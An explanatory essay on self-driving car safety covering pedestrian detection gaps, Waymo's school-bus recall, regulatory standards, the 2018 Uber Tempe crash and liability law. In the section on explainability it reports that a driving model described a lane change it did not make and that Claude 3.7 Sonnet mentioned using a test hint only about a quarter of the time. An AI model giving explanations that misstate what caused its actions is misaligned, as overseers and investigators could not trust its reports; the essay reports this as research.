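Even a car that detects everyone equally well can treat them differently. Human drivers make Black pedestrians wait about 30% longer to cross than white pedestrians, according to earlier research cited in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026). According to the paper, driving systems based on language models can inherit such biases. A detection test would miss this because the bias affects whether the car stops for a person it has already detected.

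### Whether the gaps survive in a complete car

Almost all of this evidence comes from detectors that examine single camera images. A self-driving car gets many images a second, and most robotaxis add lidar and radar. If a detector missed adults in 20% of images and children in 40%, and the misses were independent, a car that processed ten images a second would detect a child only about 0.04 seconds later than an adult on average. In practice the misses are not independent, because whatever hides a child in one image usually hides the child in the next. For a car approaching the van at 40 km/h, an extra tenth of a second turned a stop into a collision.

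Lidar supplies its own light, so it should reduce any gap in detection caused by darkness or skin tone, but it helps less with gaps caused by size. A child 1.1 metres tall has about 40% of the visible area of a 1.75-metre adult, so the child returns about 40% as many laser points at the same distance. The car may also predict a child's movements badly even when it detects the child in good time.

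No public study has settled whether these gaps persist in a driverless taxi with all its sensors, but research on ordinary cars gives some reason for concern. In 2025 IIHS reported that two of the three cars it tested with automatic emergency braking often failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothes. Those systems are far simpler than a robotaxi's, but IIHS tested whole vehicles on a track rather than running a detector on photographs.

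Crash records cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars protect all groups of pedestrians equally well. Waymo's figures separate pedestrians from cyclists but do not divide pedestrians by age, skin tone or disability, and the seven pedestrian crashes are too few to divide. Suppose one in ten of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers would have injured a child. If Waymo's cars protected children as well as everyone else, they would injure a child in about 0.7 crashes. If they prevented only 80% of such crashes, they would injure a child in 1.86. The probability of seeing exactly one such crash is 35% in the first case and 29% in the second, so investigators who saw one could hardly tell which case was true.

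Testers can answer the question much sooner on a track. They could send dummies of an adult, a child and a wheelchair user across the car's path, by day and night, and record how far away the car begins to brake. If a car travelling at 50 km/h began to brake 60 metres from the adult but 45 metres from the child, it would be reacting 1.1 seconds later to the child. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, already uses a child dummy that runs out from behind parked vehicles. Regulators could require such tests for robotaxis and publish the results for each group.

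### A repair that did not hold

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were driving past these buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

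Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November, and in December it formally recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. By 14 January 2026 the Austin district's count had reached 24, according to The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the repair had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the repair.

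NHTSA has not yet established the cause. The repair may also have made violations less frequent, since the period after it is much longer than the period before and the number of miles driven has grown. But a repair for this defect should have nearly eliminated it, and the cars continued to pass buses.

Waymo replied to The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the defect, because a car can pass a hundred stopped buses and still have an excellent crash rate, as long as no child steps out in front of it.

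A small test can easily miss a defect like this. If a repaired car still passes one stopped bus in 1,000, it has a 74% chance of getting through 300 test encounters without a mistake. Testers need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If each of the 2,895 cars meets a stopped bus once every ten school days, the fleet will have 3,000 encounters in about two weeks.

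Waymo could have its cars record every stopped school bus they meet and whether they waited, since school districts should not have to find the failures with cameras on their buses. After any recall of this kind, NHTSA should ask how often the cars waited before the repair, after it, and after each later update, because retraining the software for another purpose can undo a repair.

### The standards a vehicle must meet

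The United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, WP.29, already has a regulation for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires them to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It puts numbers on this duty for some cases. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a crash if the time left before impact, in seconds, is greater than:

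*v* / 12 + 0.35

Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the car is doing 60 km/h and the other vehicle 40, *v* is 5.6 and the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. An inspector can test this easily. But the regulation's pedestrian test involves someone walking in plain view, so a car could pass it without being tested on a child who runs out from behind a van.

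A broader UN regulation would cover driverless taxis. A working party finished the draft in January 2026 for WP.29 to consider that June. The draft compares the car with a competent and careful human driver. Companies would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Inspectors would audit the company, test the vehicle and receive reports after it goes into service. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not take effect before the very end of 2026.

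The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer overall. The government asked for evidence about the principles in 2025. It plans to allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and to bring in the full approval system in the second half of 2027.

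The British test is harder to pass than a comparison with the average driver. Suppose, for illustration, that drunk, distracted and reckless people do 5% of the driving and have 40% of the crashes. The remaining drivers have a crash rate 37% below the average. A car 20% safer than average would have 27% more crashes per mile than these careful drivers, while a car 82% safer than average would have 71% fewer. Nobody has measured the careful drivers' mileage, so British inspectors will depend heavily on driver models and staged tests.

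In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for the software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates once vehicles are on the road and can order recalls. States decide whether to require permits for self-driving vehicles.

| System | Standard for driving | Main check | Position in December 2026 |
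|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions | Tests before sale | In force, for lane keeping on motorways |
| Broader UN regulation | A competent and careful human driver | Safety case, audits, tests and later reports | Not yet usable for approvals |
| UK | A careful and competent human driver, and safer roads overall | Government authorisation, then monitoring | Pilots first, full system planned for 2027 |
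| US | No federal driving test | Recalls and state permits | In use, with federal standards in preparation |

The American system gives the earliest access to cars that work well, but the school buses show its downside. The system also depends on good information once the cars are on the road. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so no one can calculate a crash rate for most of them. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Requiring every operator to report its mileage would be an easy first step.

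### Whether a better average is enough

None of these standards explicitly requires equal protection for different groups of pedestrians. Some people think this is acceptable as long as the total number of injuries falls. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) argues that holding machines to a perfect standard slows their adoption and lets people die. About 115 Americans a day die on average in crashes involving human drivers. If a self-driving car prevents 90% of adults' injuries and 60% of children's, more children would be injured if it were kept off the road until the two figures matched.

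Critics of this view reply that people outside the car never agreed to the bargain. Some of them may also lose from it, which an average conceals. These invented figures show the injuries per year that human drivers and two self-driving cars would cause in the same city:

| Pedestrians injured | Human drivers | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults without a wheelchair | 88 | 9 | 15 |
| Children | 10 | 4 | 2 |
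| Wheelchair users | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 18 |

Car A has the better average. Children gain less from it than adults do, but they still gain, so Slotkin's argument for putting it on the road applies to them. The argument does not apply to wheelchair users, whom car A injures more often than human drivers do. Choosing car A over car B prevents two injuries a year overall but causes two more among wheelchair users. Someone who cares only about the total will still choose car A, but that choice is hard to justify to the people it endangers, particularly when another design protects every group.

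A regulator could require that no group be worse off than with human drivers. That would rule out car A until its maker fixed the fault or kept it away from places where it performs badly. But this rule alone would let a car make Black pedestrians wait 30% longer, because human drivers already make them wait that long. Where a difference like this comes from prejudice, the car should have to treat people equally. A tester can check this by sending matched pairs of pedestrians to the same crossing.

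When a gap between groups has a physical cause, such as a child's size, a deadline for narrowing it is better than a ban. The company could put the car on the road once it is safer for every group, but it would have to publish track results for each group and would lose permission to expand if it missed the deadline. Until the gap narrows, the car can slow down where its detection is weakest.

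## Establishing who is responsible after harm

Even a fleet that passes every test will sometimes injure people. Suppose the car passes the parked van at 50 km/h, because its passenger asked it to hurry, and hits the child at 30 km/h. The parents may want to know who deserves blame (moral responsibility), who will pay for the child's treatment (civil liability), whether anyone committed a crime (criminal guilt), and why the car did what it did (the duty to explain). Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. An insurer may have to pay although it did nothing wrong, and a company may owe the parents an explanation even if no driver could have avoided the collision.

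### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified her:

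| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
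| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

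At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car's planned path still went around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds the car could no longer steer around her. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and waited for the safety driver to act. It did not warn the driver during this delay. Uber said it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

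After the one-second delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the one-second delay began. Braking at a full 7 m/s² from that point would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. Removing only the delay would have cut it to about 35 mph, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised that limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. An adult hit at 23 mph is far less likely to die than one hit at 39 mph.

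The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

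### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera facing her recorded her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Neither screen was in the camera's view.

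Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive driver would not have needed to. The NTSB calculates that the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend before the crash site, which is enough time for someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react.

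Uber had made inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it had replaced its two-person crews with a single safety driver, which let it run more cars. It had cameras on its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash. It also trained them to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it anticipated a hazard that its software was not designed to account for.

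The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, took the case because the local office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. Local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported.

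The best explanation of the crash came from the NTSB, which does not assign blame. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a family that sued would have to prove the same facts with other evidence.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns its behaviour, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so holding them responsible may be unfair. In that case nobody can be held responsible, because the machine cannot take the blame either.

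The Tempe crash resembles such a case only in that nobody at Uber decided that the car should hit a pedestrian. People did decide to let the software discard a pedestrian's earlier positions, delay the brakes, switch off Volvo's system and remove the second crew member. They did not need to foresee this particular collision to know that a car with these limitations might hit someone crossing the road.

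The gap in responsibility could be wider with an end-to-end network, because no engineer writes a rule for discarding positions. But somebody still decides that the network is ready for public roads, and that person can be responsible for releasing it without enough evidence. Responsibility is harder to establish when hundreds of people may each have contributed a little to a bad design, so a company should record who approved each release and what evidence they had.

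The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, in which blame wrongly falls on a human who barely controls the system. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Vasquez is an obvious candidate because she was the only person convicted. Her lawyer told the court that with one person in the car, a crash was a matter of "not if but when". The NTSB made essentially the same point when it wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation.

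Prosecutors replied that watching the road was her only job. She could have prevented the death, and many people who find monitoring difficult still do it without streaming television. Her conduct justified holding her responsible, but it did not reduce Uber's responsibility for relying on one person whom it rarely checked.

Remote staff could be the next people blamed for crashes they had little power to prevent. Before blaming one of them for approving a path, investigators should ask whether that person had enough time, a clear enough view and the power to stop the car. A worker who had ten seconds and a delayed video feed may have made an error that the company should have expected.

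### Who pays under current law

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for driving offences committed while the car drives itself. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

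Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the vehicle's keeper liable for injuries that its operation causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Compulsory insurance covers this liability. It is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident when an automated driving function caused the harm, twice the usual limit. The German ethics code shifts much of the driver's accountability to the manufacturer, and victims can sue the manufacturer as well. A new EU directive makes such claims easier for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers software and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove.

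Under China's national Road Traffic Safety Law, compulsory insurance pays first, and drivers must pay up to 10% of a pedestrian's remaining losses even when they are not at fault. Under Shenzhen's rules for self-driving vehicles, in force since 2022, the owner or manager pays if there is no driver and can then claim from the manufacturer for a defect. *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* argues that a vehicle's operator has a duty of care to passengers but no comparable legal relationship with pedestrians. This argument is hard to accept as an account of who should pay, because both sets of rules protect people outside the vehicle.

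American states mostly leave compensation to the courts, where an injured person has to prove that somebody was negligent or that a product was defective. The injured person's own share of the fault can greatly affect the award. Koopman and Widen (2024) distinguish three systems in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. If a pedestrian has losses of $1 million and is 50% at fault, a state with pure comparative fault awards $500,000. A state with the modified version they describe awards nothing to a pedestrian who is 50% or more at fault, and a state with contributory negligence awards nothing even to one who is 1% at fault. In Germany, a child under ten normally bears no share of the fault for an accident with a motor vehicle, so the child behind the van would receive full compensation.

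In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33%. The driver had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company. Criminal courts have concentrated on the driver. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a man with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. LAist describes this as probably the first felony case of its kind. Both cars needed a human to supervise them, so neither case shows how a court would assign responsibility when no human is required to supervise.

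Few of these laws say directly what happens when a driverless car was following an instruction. The table applies their general rules:

| Place | Passenger's instruction | Remote worker's advice | Officer's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The insurer pays, then can claim from the company at fault | The insurer pays, then can claim from the worker's employer | The insurer pays, and might claim from the police if the order was negligent |
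| Germany | The keeper's insurer pays | The keeper's insurer pays, and insurance must also cover the remote supervisor | The keeper's insurer pays, and might claim from the state |
| Shenzhen | The owner or manager pays, after compulsory insurance | The same | The same |
| US states | Usually the company, if the victim proves negligence or a defect | Usually the company, as the worker's employer | The company if the car drove carelessly; officers often have legal immunity |

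An officer's order does not excuse careless driving. German traffic rules state that an officer's signals override other rules but do not release road users from their duty of care.

The passenger's legal position is least clear in the United States. According to Hindin (2022), California's vehicle code defined an autonomous vehicle's operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Read literally, this could include a passenger who taps a button to start the ride. Hindin argues that the manufacturer or software designer is a better candidate and that legislators should make this clear. A passenger who says "hurry" cannot see the information the planner uses or set its limits, so the company that lets the word change the car's speed should be liable for any resulting harm. The answer might differ if a passenger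 tampers with the car or lies about an emergency.

Criminal law on harm by automated vehicles also varies by country. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares the rules developed by Singapore, France and the UK. France, for example, makes the manufacturer criminally responsible for some offences committed while the system is driving.

### What the car has to record

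ITU (2021), the United Nations telecommunications agency, asks what data people would expect after an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly with no witnesses. Its survey found that people care strongly about whether the car stops, calls the police and records the scene. But a recording of the scene shows only what happened. To find out why the car hit the child beside the van, an investigator would need:

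- the sensor data from before, during and after the collision
- every object the software detected, with each change of label and predicted path
- every instruction, who gave it, how the software interpreted it and whether the car complied
- messages to and from remote staff, with any delay
- the trajectories the planner considered, including those it rejected
- each trajectory's score, divided into items such as progress and collision risk
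- the exact software version and settings, including the driving style
- the commands sent to the brakes and steering, and how the car responded

The scores could show that the car would have passed the van at 40 km/h if the passenger had not asked it to hurry. Without them, the company could say that the planner had simply rated 50 km/h as safe.

The planner's records are small enough to store easily. Suppose a planner considers 100 trajectories ten times a second, and each has 100 points of 20 bytes. That comes to 2 megabytes a second, or 80 megabytes for the 30 seconds before a collision and the 10 seconds after. Raw sensor data takes far more space, but the car can overwrite it continuously and keep it only after a collision, hard braking or a complaint. The same approach limits how much of the passengers' conversation the car keeps.

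German law requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store its position, speed, software version and any commands it receives from outside, but not the trajectories the software rejected or the scores it gave them. Storing those too would help investigators establish responsibility. It would also help if an independent body automatically received a copy of the records after a serious collision, since Cruise's initial reports to regulators about its 2023 crash omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

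### Whether a driving model can explain itself

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software had separate stages that each left a record. The labels showed that the problem began in perception, and the braking log showed what happened next. An end-to-end network may leave no list of alternatives or scores to inspect. *According to Whose Morals?* notes that it is hard to say afterwards why a deep-learning system caused an accident.

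Some driving models produce a written explanation along with the trajectory, such as "slowing for the cyclist", but the network may have slowed for another reason. In the tests by You and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 described a lane change while staying in its lane. Language models have a similar problem. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions, and when their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may be more reliable, but an explanation that sounds right is still weak evidence of what caused an action.

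Investigators can test an explanation by rerunning the same network with one thing changed. If the explanation is that the car slowed for a cyclist, they can remove the cyclist from the recorded scene. If the car still slows, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. They can test the effect of an instruction in the same way. Suppose the network passes the van at more than 45 km/h in 90 of 100 reruns with the word "hurry" and in 5 of 100 without it. The instruction was then the main reason the car passed at that speed, even if the model's explanation gave a different one.

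Investigators can rerun the network on edited versions of the scene to see which inputs mattered. They need the exact network, its inputs and any random numbers it used, so a company that overwrites old versions destroys the evidence. The network may also behave oddly because an edited scene is unnatural. Even a successful rerun does not provide the kind of reason a human driver could give in court. If a company uses a separate layer to check the network's trajectories, that layer should at least record which checks each trajectory passed or failed.

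### Holding the computer to a driver's standard

Victims might not need to explain the software. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a new legal category, the "computer driver". Under this proposal, the manufacturer is liable for negligence if the car drives in a way that would be negligent for a human. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) explains that the court compares the car's driving with that of a reasonable driver, not an average one.

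Koopman and Widen give the example of a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The person who switched on its self-driving mode is asleep in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer had invited them to be, and the police arrest them. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible for the negligence because a human driver who ran the light would be negligent, and nobody would have to find the faulty code to establish this.

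The manufacturer could not defend itself by pointing to a good safety record. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide. The manufacturer could still argue that the victim was partly at fault. A companion paper, *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, sets out when a human who shares the driving is also negligent. Its rules require effective monitoring of the human, who must step in when a reasonable person would know to do so.

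A human driver who had Herzberg in view for several seconds in Tempe and did not slow down would probably have been negligent. By that standard, the family could have sued Uber for its software's driving, and Vasquez's inattention would not have been the only negligence in the case.

One objection is that the law does not need a new category. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* argues that product liability has adapted to many technologies and can adapt to this one. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, adds that courts have established fault in earlier deaths caused by software without identifying the faulty line of code. Widen and Koopman's best reply is that a product case usually needs expensive experts to argue about the design, which may be worth paying for after a death but not after a broken wrist.

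Others think the proposal requires victims to prove too much. Wittenberg prefers strict product liability, which makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the manufacturer was not negligent. But the victim still has to prove the defect, which may be no easier than proving that the car ran a red light.

The case of the child behind the van shows a more serious weakness. The car braked and hit the child at 30 km/h, whereas a human driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have hit the child at 50 km/h. Because the car did better than a reasonable driver in the last second, the parents would have to prove that its approach speed was negligent. If 50 km/h was the legal limit, they might lose and receive nothing. In Germany the keeper's insurer would pay without proof of negligence.

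A company whose self-driving cars are as safe as it says can afford to pay for every injury, regardless of fault, though companies might object that this would make the cars too expensive. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on its benchmark. If each crash cost $100,000, an invented figure, paying for all of them would cost 6.7 cents a mile for Waymo's cars and 37.7 cents for the human drivers.

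Automatic payment also has a drawback, since a company can treat it as a business expense and never have to admit that its car drove badly, so the two approaches work better together. An insurer should pay the child's family promptly whoever was at fault, then recover the money from the manufacturer if it can show that the computer drove negligently. Insurers have the money for experts and see many similar crashes, so they are better able than the parents to prove that the car was going too fast past the van.
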